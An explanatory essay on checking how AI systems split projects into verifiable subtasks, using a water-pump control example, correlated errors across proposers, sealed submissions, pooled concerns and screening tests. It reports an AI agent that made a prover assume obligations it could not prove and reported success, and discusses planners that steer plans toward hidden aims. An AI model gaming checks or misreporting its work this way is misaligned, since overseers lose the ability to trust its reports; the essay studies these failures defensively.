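# Cross-checking AI task decompositions with debate and multiple independent proposers

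## What a decomposition decides and what certificates leave unchecked

Task decomposition means splitting a project into smaller tasks that people or AI systems can carry out and check one at a time. It matters for AI safety because one cautious way to use an AI system that nobody fully trusts is to accept only answers that come with checkable evidence, and such evidence exists mainly for small, precisely stated questions. Someone therefore has to split a large project into such questions, and a careless or malicious split can ruin the project even if every answer is correct. Cross-checking guards against this by having several AI systems propose splits, having other systems attack the proposals, and choosing at random among those that survive.

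### An AI that has to supply certificates

The strictest version of such a system comes from thought experiments about an AI with unknown and possibly hostile goals. In *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, the AI must prove a formally stated theorem. Its output goes only to a theorem checker, which reports one bit, whether the proof is correct, and then discards the proof. The same arrangement works for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, however long it took to find. For example, two factors certify that a large number is not prime, and one multiplication confirms them. *Provably safe systems* (2023) relies on this property to argue that people can demand proofs even from AI systems whose workings they cannot read, because the check gives the same result whatever the system's goals.

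In the wider sense that matters for engineering, a certificate is any evidence supplied with an answer that is much easier to check than the answer was to find. The usual example is a formal proof that a program meets its specification. Such a proof covers only what the specification states, which can be very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an existing pipeline in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one standard benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, probably because the example in the model's prompt had none either.

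Nobody has formally defined what it means for a large project such as a town's waterworks to run well, so there is no theorem whose proof would show that it will. Even where a formal statement exists, AI provers often stall if they try to prove it all at once. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI agents prove properties of real system designs, counted 537 failed attempts in which the agent passed the whole proof to automated tools without first breaking it up.

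So someone has to write a *decomposition*, or plan, which consists of the subtasks, a specification for each, the dependencies between them, and the claim that together they complete the project. A model that submits a decomposition is a *proposer*. A *certified subtask* is one whose answer came with a certificate that passed its check. A *critic* is a model rewarded for finding faults in a decomposition, and a *judge*, human or model, decides whether a criticism stands or which side has won a debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labour in code review. One model submits a large change to a program, a second claims that some function returns a wrong value, and the two narrow their dispute until it depends on which version of a library runs in production. The judge can look that up without understanding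 the rest of the change.

### Plan A

Suppose a town water utility wants software to control the pumps that feed its mains. Its stated goal is to keep the pressure in the mains between 3 and 6 bar at the lowest electricity cost. A planner proposes Plan A, which gives each component of the software its own subtask.

| Subtask | What its specification requires |
|---|---|
| Sensor reader | Convert the pressure sensor's signal into a value in bar and pass it on every second |
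| Demand forecaster | Return an estimate of the next hour's water use that never exceeds the station's capacity |
| Pump controller | Speed the pumps up while the reported pressure is below 4 bar, slow them down while it is above 5, and otherwise follow the forecast |
| Emergency stop | Halt all pumps within two seconds of a reported pressure above 6 bar |
| Operator display | Show the latest reported pressure and log every command to the pumps |

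For each subtask an AI delivers code with a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. All five proofs pass.

One night the pressure sensor sticks at 3.9 bar, a normal value, so the display shows nothing odd. The controller speeds up the pumps, as its specification requires. The reading doesn't change, so the controller keeps speeding them up until a main bursts. The emergency stop never triggers because the reported pressure never passes 6 bar. All five proofs still hold, because no subtask, and therefore no certificate, covers a sensor that fails while reporting a normal value.

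Something close to this happened at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri that pumps water up to a mountaintop reservoir. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) describes the investigation carried out for the federal regulator. In November 2004 the operator fitted a liner to stop leaks and replaced the water-level instruments. The liner worked well, cutting leakage to about 5 cubic feet per second, but the operator left the pipe that held the new pressure instruments unanchored, because bolts into the concrete would have pierced the liner. On 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled the reservoir, and it emptied within about 25 minutes through a breach about 720 feet wide at the top. According to BTW Media's summary of the panel's findings, the instruments had come loose and understated the water level. The emergency probes also sat higher than the lower parts of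 the wall. Nobody had formally proved anything about these controls, so the case illustrates the kind of fault but is not evidence about certificates.

### Three ways to fail with every proof intact

The *unverified residue* is whatever no certificate covers. A little notation helps to divide it up. The proof for component *i* shows that the component satisfies its specification Sᵢ provided that certain assumptions Aᵢ hold. Let G be the project's goal as stated. The project then still depends on three claims:

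- sufficiency: S₁ to S₅, together with the facts about pipes, pumps and sensors, imply G;
- fit between parts: each assumption Aᵢ actually holds, given what the other components and the surroundings supply;
- service to the real goal: achieving G gives people what they wanted from the project.

Plan A fails on sufficiency because its specifications concern the reported pressure, its goal concerns the pressure in the pipes, and nothing in the plan connects the two when the sensor sticks. Safety engineers know this gap from assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, built by dividing a main claim into subclaims and attaching evidence to them. Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, call a case supported only if the evidence is adequate for each goal it backs and each division into subgoals is sound. In their small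 example, the division is clearly sound, because event *a* must come before event *b* if *a* comes before *c* and *c* before *b*, but nobody has shown that Plan A's division is sound. Under *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the planner would write the missing link as a side claim ("these five specifications suffice"), so that its lack of support stays visible.

Gaps of this kind turn up in real verified software. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports on security software that AI agents wrote and verified under his supervision. The prover accepted all 49,280 proof obligations, but the agent had swapped two fields in the session-key formula in its code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The proof missed the error because no specification stated the order of the fields. The handshake succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed. *Lean proved this program was correct; then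 I found a bug* describes over 105 million automated tests of a compression library that AI agents had written and verified. The tests found no memory faults in the proved code, but a 156-byte file could crash the program through its archive parser, for which nobody had written any theorems.

Subtasks can fail to fit together even when the list of them is complete. In a variant of Plan A, the sensor reader passes on a value every ten seconds, while the proof for the emergency stop assumes a value no more than one second old. Each proof is valid by itself, but the pumps can run at a dangerous pressure for ten seconds. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) documents a real case in which engineers had verified a piece of code against a simplified stand-in for other code it calls, and a bug in the stand-in hid an error in the specification. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*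 (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) makes the general point that accidents can come from components that all work but interact unsafely.

Current models find it much harder to make parts fit together than to get each part right on its own. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, asked language models to write specifications that would hold across programs of two to five functions calling one another. The models had passed verification more than 58% of the time on earlier single-function benchmarks, but the best of them reached only 2% on chains of functions, with eight attempts per program. Newer models may do better.

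Proofs are least able to establish whether meeting the stated goal serves the real one. The utility's stated goal concerns pressure in the mains, and a system could meet it fully while the houses on the hill get only a trickle every morning. Vempaty and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a program should return the largest number in a list but its specification accepts any result that is not negative. The program returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, and its proof passes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the move from "something measured" to "something useful" as a separate type of step that needs its own justification. Its example is an argument that infers the damage AI-enabled cyberattacks will do from the damage done by past cyberattacks.

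The boundary between the parts depends on how people state the goal. If the utility had asked only that the *reported* pressure stay below 6 bar, the main would still have burst, but Plan A would have been sufficient for the goal as stated, and the stuck sensor would have counted as a failure to serve the real goal.

The best available figure for how often programs fail despite accepted proofs comes from a second pipeline in *Verified but Vacuous*. This pipeline closely resembles Plan A. A planner agent splits a programming problem into components, and every component has an accepted proof. On two benchmarks, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) still failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues do not attribute the failures to one cause. They could come from weak specifications, faulty composition, translation into the final programming language or errors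 in the tests themselves. The problems were also short exercises, so the figures are only a rough measure of all failures after the proofs pass, and they don't show how many the planner caused.

### Where the checker covers the combination too

Decompositions are easier to check in mathematics, because a mathematician who splits a theorem into lemmas must also prove the theorem from them, and the proof checker examines that step too. If a lemma is missing or two lemmas do not fit together, the proof of the theorem fails. In *TLAPS-Bench*, agents sometimes proved the helper lemmas but never completed the argument connecting them to the target, and the benchmark scores such attempts as incomplete proofs. By that standard, Plan A would fail because it has five proofs but no argument linking them.

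Some engineering problems allow the same discipline. *SLED-IFV* (2026) is a method for proving that secret data in a chip cannot leak. A language model proposes how to split the problem, but a separate solver must prove every obligation the split creates, and further controls stop the model from changing the original property or adding assumptions. A bad split can waste time but cannot yield an accepted proof. A good split saves a lot of time. For one processor, the solver had found no proof after 12 hours, but with the model's help it finished in under a minute.

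A proof certificate does not establish that a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, because, as *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* points out, no proof obligation covers this. One also has to trust the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug in the proof assistant Lean, present in all stable versions up to 4.33.1, that let a tiny bogus proof of the theorem pass.

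The utility could turn its project into a theorem in part, by writing a mathematical model of the pipes, pumps and sensors and requiring a proof that the five specifications imply safe pressure in that model. The certificate would then cover sufficiency and fit. But the model would have to allow for a sensor that sticks at a normal value, and whoever overlooked this in the plan may well overlook it in the model. *Provably safe systems* expresses confidence that people can model physical and even social systems precisely. The more often they can, the less cross-checking is needed, but for most large projects today nobody has such a model.

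### Mistaken planners and steering planners

A planner that never thought of stuck sensors and one that deliberately left them out could both produce Plan A, with the same text and the same proofs.

A *mistaken* planner tries to serve the project but gets something wrong, while a *steering* planner picks a plan that will pass the checks but serves its own aim. *Unexploitable search* gives the example of a deceptive AI that advises on research priorities. Each piece of advice is sound, but the AI systematically fails to mention what the researchers have overlooked. Because many different answers are acceptable, the AI can pursue a hidden aim without lowering its score, which is called the exploitable search problem.

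Philipp saw both an ordinary mistake and something closer to steering in the same project. For one encryption scheme, the agent wrote an encoder that was correct for the smallest setting but wrong for the larger ones, and standard test data exposed the error. On another occasion, the agent could not prove certain obligations, so it made the prover assume them and reported success. After a rule was added against this, it excluded code from proof in many places instead. Unlike an honest mistake, these workarounds show an agent working against the check, though they do not show a hidden long-term aim.

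The safeguards work differently against oversights and deliberate steering. A second planner with different habits may well include the sensor that the first one forgot, but two steering planners with a common aim may both leave it out. A critic can point out a mistake and expect the planner to correct it, whereas a steering planner has reason to defend its plan and hide its flaws well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a dishonest debater can split an easy problem into subproblems that nobody can solve. Choosing a plan at random takes the final choice away from a steering planner, but it doesn't fix an oversight that every plan contains.

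### Who chooses the plan

A human could choose the decomposition. People know best what the town wants, but a large project is too big for one person to survey, and the options usually come from the AI. Philipp, who wrote no code or proofs himself, gave strategic hints and chose among alternatives the agent proposed. The AI that answers the subtasks could choose instead. It can usefully judge what it is able to prove, but it could also leave out whatever it cannot prove, or deliberately leave out things it could. Letting it choose also restores much of the influence that the certificates took away, because it can mislead through its choice of subtasks even if all its answers are true.

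The third candidate is a separate AI, which has no answers of its own to protect. But its plan doesn't come with a certificate either, and this AI may have the same blind spots as the one that does the work. The pipeline of Vempaty and colleagues used a single model, Claude Opus 4.7, for the planner and for the agents that wrote the specifications, code and proofs.

Cross-checking therefore doesn't let any single planner choose the plan. Several proposers submit plans independently. Screening removes the plans that fail the stated checks, and comparison shows where the rest differ. Critics then raise objections to the remaining plans and a judge rules on them, using a debate when nobody can point to the flaw. The final plan is drawn at random from those that pass.

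## Getting proposals from planners that do not share mistakes

A second planner helps the water utility only if its plan sometimes covers problems that the first plan misses. If both plans assume the reported pressure is correct, neither covers a stuck sensor. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that several models make on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent. To limit these errors, the utility has to decide how many proposers to ask, whose models to use, what to tell them, and how to stop each from seeing the others' plans before it submits its own.

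### How many proposers to ask

A little algebra shows why adding proposers soon stops helping. Suppose there are *k* proposers, and let Xᵢ equal 1 if proposer *i* makes a mistake on some item and 0 if it doesn't. Assume that every Xᵢ has the same variance σ² and that every pair has the same correlation φ. If two proposers err independently, φ is 0. If they always err together, it is 1. The share of proposers who get the item wrong is the average of the Xᵢ, and the variance of that average is

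(1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²] = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ].

With *n* fully independent proposers the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

This *n* is the *effective number of proposers*, the number of independent proposers that would carry as much information as the *k* correlated ones. Survey statisticians use the same formula for samples in which neighbours tend to answer alike. When *φ* differs between pairs, the formula uses the mean over all pairs. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/φ, so at a correlation of 0.39 a thousand proposers would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

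That value of φ comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven families as judges. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so their effective number was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

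The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. The other 29 were unanimous mistakes, and independent judges would have made almost none. So if nine planners all omit a precaution, that is much weaker evidence that it is unnecessary than nine independent omissions would be.

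Some of these "errors" may be defensible minority readings, because the annotators themselves often disagreed. But when Kohli kept only the items on which at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. Among more sophisticated ways of combining the verdicts, the best stable method recovered at most 11% of the gap to independence, even though some of the methods had access to the right answers.

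A panel of product-catalogue checkers had almost the same correlation but seemed to gain much more from majority voting. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) ran seven models with three prompts each, and used the resulting 21 judges to check whether a product description supported a stated attribute, for example that a laptop stand is silver. The mean correlation was 0.36 and the effective number of judges was about 2.6. The majority vote matched the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single judge did better.

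Part of that success comes from how the comparison was made. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 88.9% of the labels without human review because the panel's majority agreed with those labels, so a judge that dissented on one of them was counted as wrong even if it was right. An expert who rechecked 400 of the accepted labels overturned only 12, and none of the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed. Most of the labels are therefore probably sound, but the comparison still favours the panel over its members. The task also had fairly clear answers, whereas planning a waterworks leaves far more room for planners to miss the same thing.

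Three to five proposers seem a reasonable start. In Kohli's data, five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent ones, and adding four more raised that by 0.22. Lowering the correlation between proposers would help more than adding proposers. If the correlation φ fell from 0.39 to 0.20, nine judges would be equivalent to 3.5 independent ones instead of 2.2.

### Which developers to ask

Using models from different developers lowers the correlation, but only modestly. In *SynthAVE*, three models with one prompt each reached an accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Kohli found a correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same developer and 0.39 between judges from different ones. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only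 the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

Writing software is more like planning a project than judging a pair of sentences is, since the author works from a written brief and has to make many connected choices. Software engineers have also studied the same question for decades. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the system follows the majority. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

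In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts this experiment and repeats it with AI.

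Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a 200-case entry test and were then run on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

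Voting still reduced the failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. The share that never failed rose only from 56% of single programs (27 of 48) to 68% of groups (11,844). Much of the drop in the mean was due to one bad program, which two better programs could always outvote. It failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures of the 48 programs.

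The vote could not remove a shared mistake. The published results show 429 joint failures, 5,452 groups that fail at least once and a mean of 130.99 failures per group. These are exactly the figures that would result if 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on a further 10. Ron and colleagues inspected the code and found a likely cause. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle a smaller circle is enough, so these programs wrongly concluded that the points would not fit.

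One specification can't show how common such cases are. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed a basic test, combined the remaining ones in groups by voting, and compared the actual gain in reliability with the gain that independent failures would have brought.

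| How the three programs in a group differed | Share of the independent gain achieved |
|---|---|
| All groups together | 0.43 |
| All three from the same model | 0.27 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 |
| All three in the same language | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 |
| All three from the same style of prompt | 0.41 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 |

Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The benchmark for independence treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, so some of the shortfall against it reflects hard tests that almost any program would fail. The ranking of the choices is still useful to someone assembling planners. Using a different model matters most, and using a different prompt matters little, even when the prompt asks for an unconventional solution.

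Programs that failed on different inputs sometimes contained the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most came from the same mistake, which was to rely on overall features of a grid, such as its dimensions, and ignore how its contents were arranged. Similarly, one plan might leave out the backup sensor and another the alarm for frozen readings, because both assume that the sensor's readings are correct.

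The failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed. Part of that increase occurs because the measure of overlap grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. But if the effect is real, it is a problem for the utility, which wants a second planner for unusual conditions such as a sensor that sticks at a normal value.

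It is less clear whether better models share more mistakes or fewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even after accounting for company.

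Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two good models often agree simply because both are right, so Goel and colleagues subtracted the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

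They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code, where stronger models' failures were less alike. On one problem they inspected, 254 programs ran out of time because they used a slow method. Four models wrote 209 of those programs, and the strongest models never made that mistake. So strong models may fail differently from weaker ones because they avoid simple errors, while still sharing their remaining errors with each other. The kind of task may matter too, since a program can go wrong in many more ways than an answer with four options. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest models. A utility that wants to ask only the most capable planners should therefore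 expect considerable overlap in their mistakes until it has measured otherwise.

Choosing planners from different companies is a poor substitute for measuring how often they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though no public statement connected the two. Before choosing, the utility can give the candidates some old projects with known flaws and compare which flaws they miss. It can then take the strongest planner and add others that catch flaws the strongest one misses, even if they are somewhat weaker overall. In the software study, the least similar pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the independent gain with three programs, well above the average.

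### What to tell the proposers

All the proposers need the same goal and the same fixed limits, or their plans will address different problems. But the rest of the brief can lead them all into the same mistake. Suppose an engineer at the utility writes that "the sensor gives the pressure in the main every second". Each proposer then has a reason to treat the reading as the pressure. Models from three developers could all produce versions of Plan A because they started from that sentence, even if they had no habits in common.

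Extra proposers can't repair this. Let *h* be the probability that the brief hides a flaw from everyone, and let *p* be the probability that a proposer misses it when the brief doesn't hide it. If the proposers are otherwise independent, the chance that all *k* miss the flaw is

h + (1 − h)pᵏ.

The second term shrinks quickly as *k* grows, but the first does not change. If the brief makes the flaw impossible to spot one time in twenty, at least 5% of such projects will go ahead without anyone noticing it.

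The idea is old in software engineering. Ron and colleagues cite Eckhardt and Lee, who argued that programmers with similar backgrounds will misread an unclear specification in similar ways. In the repeated experiment, for example, the specification did not make clear how a program should measure an angle. Two methods that are equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different results near a threshold because the program compared numbers with a tolerance. Ron and colleagues describe failures from this cause in programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had chosen a different method from the reference program.

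An ambiguity like that can even be useful, because proposers who resolve it differently reveal it. A false statement or an omission that every proposer accepts is worse, because their plans then agree and don't reveal it. In their summary, Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but from reading the code, they trace the main shared failure to the wrong circle, which was a mistake in the geometry. A better brief would have removed the smaller problem but probably not the larger one.

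Rewording the brief for each proposer achieves very little. When Kohli rephrased the judges' instructions or reversed the order of the possible answers, the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 1.94. The utility should instead give each proposer different information. One could get the engineer's summary, another the original drawings and maintenance records, and a third a summary by a pump operator. The maintenance records may well show that a sensor has stuck before.

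It can also ask every proposer to begin by listing the statements in the brief that it accepted without checking. Someone can then check a statement such as "the sensor reading is the real pressure" even if all the proposers relied on it. Varying the information makes the plans harder to compare, because they will also differ wherever one proposer knew something the others did not, and somebody has to sort out those differences.

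### Keeping the submissions sealed

Each proposer should finish its plan before it can see any of the others. A second planner that reads Plan A first may keep the five components, improve two specifications and return something that looks like an independent confirmation. The utility could not tell whether the second planner had considered stuck sensors and dismissed them or had just followed Plan A's structure. Copying of this kind pushes φ in the formula towards 1.

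The proposers work in separate sessions, with no shared memory, files or search results that contain another proposer's draft. The utility stores every plan before anyone reads any of them. Proposers may revise their plans later, but the utility should keep the originals, because only those show what each proposer noticed on its own.

A proposer's questions should also be kept from the other proposers until their first plans are in. If one proposer asks what happens when the pressure sensor fails, the utility should answer only that proposer and record the question as a concern. Sharing the question earlier would improve the other plans, but the utility could no longer learn who else would have thought of it.

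Sealing the proposals prevents planners from copying each other, but it doesn't remove the habits they share. The programmers in the 1986 experiment did not communicate, and their programs still failed on some of the same inputs. Sealing also can't stop models from coordinating by predicting what the others will write.

### Pooling concerns instead of counting votes

Once the plans are in, the utility can pool them by collecting every precaution and concern from all the plans and checking each one on its merits. Adopting only what most of the plans contain would lose much of the benefit of using several planners. If two planners overlook the stuck sensor and the third adds a backup, a majority vote removes the backup.

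Majority voting is less reliable when models share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. The vote beat the average model, which scored about 0.75, so it has some value for a user who doesn't know which model is best. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority that shares a misconception outvotes the few models that answer correctly.

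At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random would include the right option 98.7% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the models together knew almost everything. A pool of answers is of little use unless someone can pick out the right one, and in the legal test that person would already have to know the law.

Concerns about a plan are often easier to judge than to think of. Once somebody asks what happens if the sensor sticks at 3.9 bar, an engineer can follow the reading through Plan A and see within minutes that the pumps never stop, no matter how many planners raised the point. This claim rests on reasoning about how such concerns work, and the legal test does not measure it. Some concerns are also too technical to check quickly, and a large pool will contain many false or trivial ones that take time to review.

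The repeated Knight–Leveson experiment gives a rough idea of the difference. If 18 of the 48 programs share the main mistake, at least two of them appear in 31% of all groups of three, and the vote goes wrong in those groups. All three programs share the mistake in under 5% of all groups. In the other groups where the vote fails, one program disagrees with the other two, and an engineer could use that disagreement to see where to look.

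The same comparison for the stuck sensor requires an assumption about how often planners miss it. If each of three planners independently misses it with probability 0.2, all three miss it with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Under the same assumptions, there is a 10.4% chance that at least two miss it, in which case a majority vote would leave the fault in the plan.

Correlation changes both figures. One way to model it is to suppose that some flaws are harder to notice than others. Each flaw then has its own miss rate, and the planners miss it independently at that rate. The *beta-binomial model* lets the miss rate vary from flaw to flaw according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. The mean miss rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two planners is 1/(a + b + 1). A mean of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.39 require *a* ≈ 0.313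 and *b* ≈ 1.251. The chance that all three planners miss the flaw is then

[a / (a + b)] × [(a + 1) / (a + b + 1)] × [(a + 2) / (a + b + 2)] = 0.2 × 0.512 × 0.649,

or about 6.6%. That is eight times the figure for independent planners but still a third of the risk with a single one. With a majority vote the fault would get through 17.4% of the time, which is hardly better than asking one planner.

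| Proposers | Effective number at φ = 0.39 | All miss the fault if independent | All miss it at φ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.8% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.03% | 3.7% |
| 9 | 2.2 | 0.00005% | 1.9% |

The effective number levels off because it describes the average of all the proposers' judgments, which is what matters in a vote. With pooling, it is enough for one planner to notice a problem, so adding proposers keeps helping a little. But going from five to nine proposers adds less than two percentage points, and each extra plan adds concerns that somebody has to check.

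These figures depend on how the correlation is modelled as well as on φ. If the whole correlation of 0.39 came from a brief that sometimes hides the fault from everyone, all three planners would miss it about 9% of the time, and adding more planners would hardly change that. The value of 0.39 also comes from models that judged pairs of sentences. Planners' mistakes could be less alike than that, because planners have far more ways to differ, or more alike, because they may share habits about how to divide up a project.

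To replace the borrowed value with its own, the utility can collect past projects whose flaws are now known, have each candidate plan them from the original documents, and record which flaws each plan fails to cover. These projects should be unlikely to appear in the models' training data, because otherwise a planner may recall the accident rather than predict it. In Kohli's data, the effective number stabilized after about 200 items, so a handful of past failures would give only a rough estimate.

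If a model sorts the pooled concerns, it should also differ from the proposers, because a model that shares a proposer's blind spot may dismiss the one concern that would have exposed it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

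## Screening the plans and comparing those that differ for good reasons

Proposers who work separately also write up their plans differently. One may describe the pump controller in a page of prose and another in a single line of a diagram, so a reader can easily miss that both plans contain the same precaution, or that only one does. The utility therefore asks all proposers to fill in the same form. It rejects the plans that fail a few quick tests, then looks at where the remaining plans differ.

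### The form of a plan

The form has five entries for each subtask. For the emergency stop in Plan A, they might read as follows.

| Entry | Emergency stop in Plan A |
|---|---|
| Subtask | Emergency stop |
| Specification | Halt all pumps within two seconds of a reported pressure above 6 bar |
| Type of certificate | Machine-checked proof that the code meets the specification |
| Dependencies | Receives the reported pressure from the sensor reader and overrides the pump controller |
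| Assumptions | Each reported value is at most one second old |

The proposer also writes one argument for why the subtasks together achieve the goal. This argument has to use the words of the goal, so for Plan A it needs a sentence connecting the reported pressure with the pressure in the mains. If the proposer writes that the two are always equal, that claim goes on the list of assumptions, where somebody can question it. If the proposer leaves the sentence out, the gap is visible. A proposer can still hide the gap by writing "the pressure" throughout, so the form should require proposers to define each quantity once and keep to the definition.

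*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes a similar record for AI agents. The record lists the subtasks, their order, the data passed between them and a completion condition for each. It doesn't include assumptions or a sufficiency argument, so Plan A would look complete in this format.

Proposers should state each specification in ordinary language as well as in formal terms, because the formal version often means something else. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The review gives most of its main claims the lowest rating for certainty, so the true range could be quite different. Comparing the two versions is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort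 and a proof is worthless if the specification is wrong.

### Screening tests

Before the plans arrive, people at the utility list requirements and hazards, such as "pressure in the mains above 6 bar" and "loss of power". For each plan, a checker, human or model, marks every item as handled by a specification, set aside by an assumption, or not mentioned. *Coverage* is the share of items handled by a specification. The checker reports the items set aside by assumption separately, since a plan could otherwise reach full coverage by assuming every hazard away.

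The result depends heavily on how people word the hazard list. If an item reads "loss of the sensor signal", Plan A's proposer can claim to handle it, because the display would stop updating and an operator would notice. Plan A fails if the item instead reads "sensor reports a normal but false value". The utility should also withhold some of the hazards from the proposers. A proposer that has the whole list can write one subtask per item, and full coverage would then show little except that it had read the list.

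A second test checks the dependencies between subtasks. For each one, a program can check that some subtask produces the required input in the right type and unit. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well two neighbouring steps fit by dividing the number of input types that the earlier step can supply by the number that the later step accepts. The paper also shows that a plan can be wrong even when the types match. In its example, a plan sends a poster to the tool meant for a chart and the chart to the tool meant for the poster, and the types match because both files are images.

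The checker should therefore compare assumptions as well as types. Each assumption behind a subtask must appear either in another subtask's specification or on the plan's list of assumptions about the outside world. This catches the variant of Plan A in which the sensor reader is too slow for the emergency stop. Afoud and Wu propose a similar check of whether the types fit and whether the parts concern the same things, but they did not include it in their 47-run pilot study.

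The last test is whether a reader can rebuild the whole from the parts alone. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) applied it to benchmark questions that a language model had split into steps. One question is how much a woman earns each day by selling eggs, and the steps are to add up the eggs she uses, subtract them from the total and multiply the rest by the price. A second model received the intermediate steps and their answers, without the original question, and had to work out the final answer. If no step mentions the price of an egg, that model can't finish, even if every step is correct.

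The second model succeeded on 99.09% of a set of questions about dates and times, 87.52% of a set of school maths problems and 99.31% of a set of harder maths problems. An and colleagues also call this figure coverage, but it is not the share of hazards handled. Before the main experiments, they discarded every question that the first model failed to solve at any stage when given its own partial answers. That left 773 of the 1,324 harder maths problems. The percentages probably refer to the remaining questions, in which case they describe decompositions that had already passed one quality check.

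Each of these questions also had one known answer, unlike a project. The utility can adapt the test by giving a model Plan A's subtasks and specifications without the goal and asking what the finished system will guarantee. A careful model would answer that the system reacts in certain ways to the *reported* pressure, and anyone who compares this with the goal can see what is missing. But a model that knows what waterworks are for may fill the gap itself and answer that the system keeps the mains at a safe pressure. The utility should therefore ask the model to list every fact it needed that the specifications did not provide.

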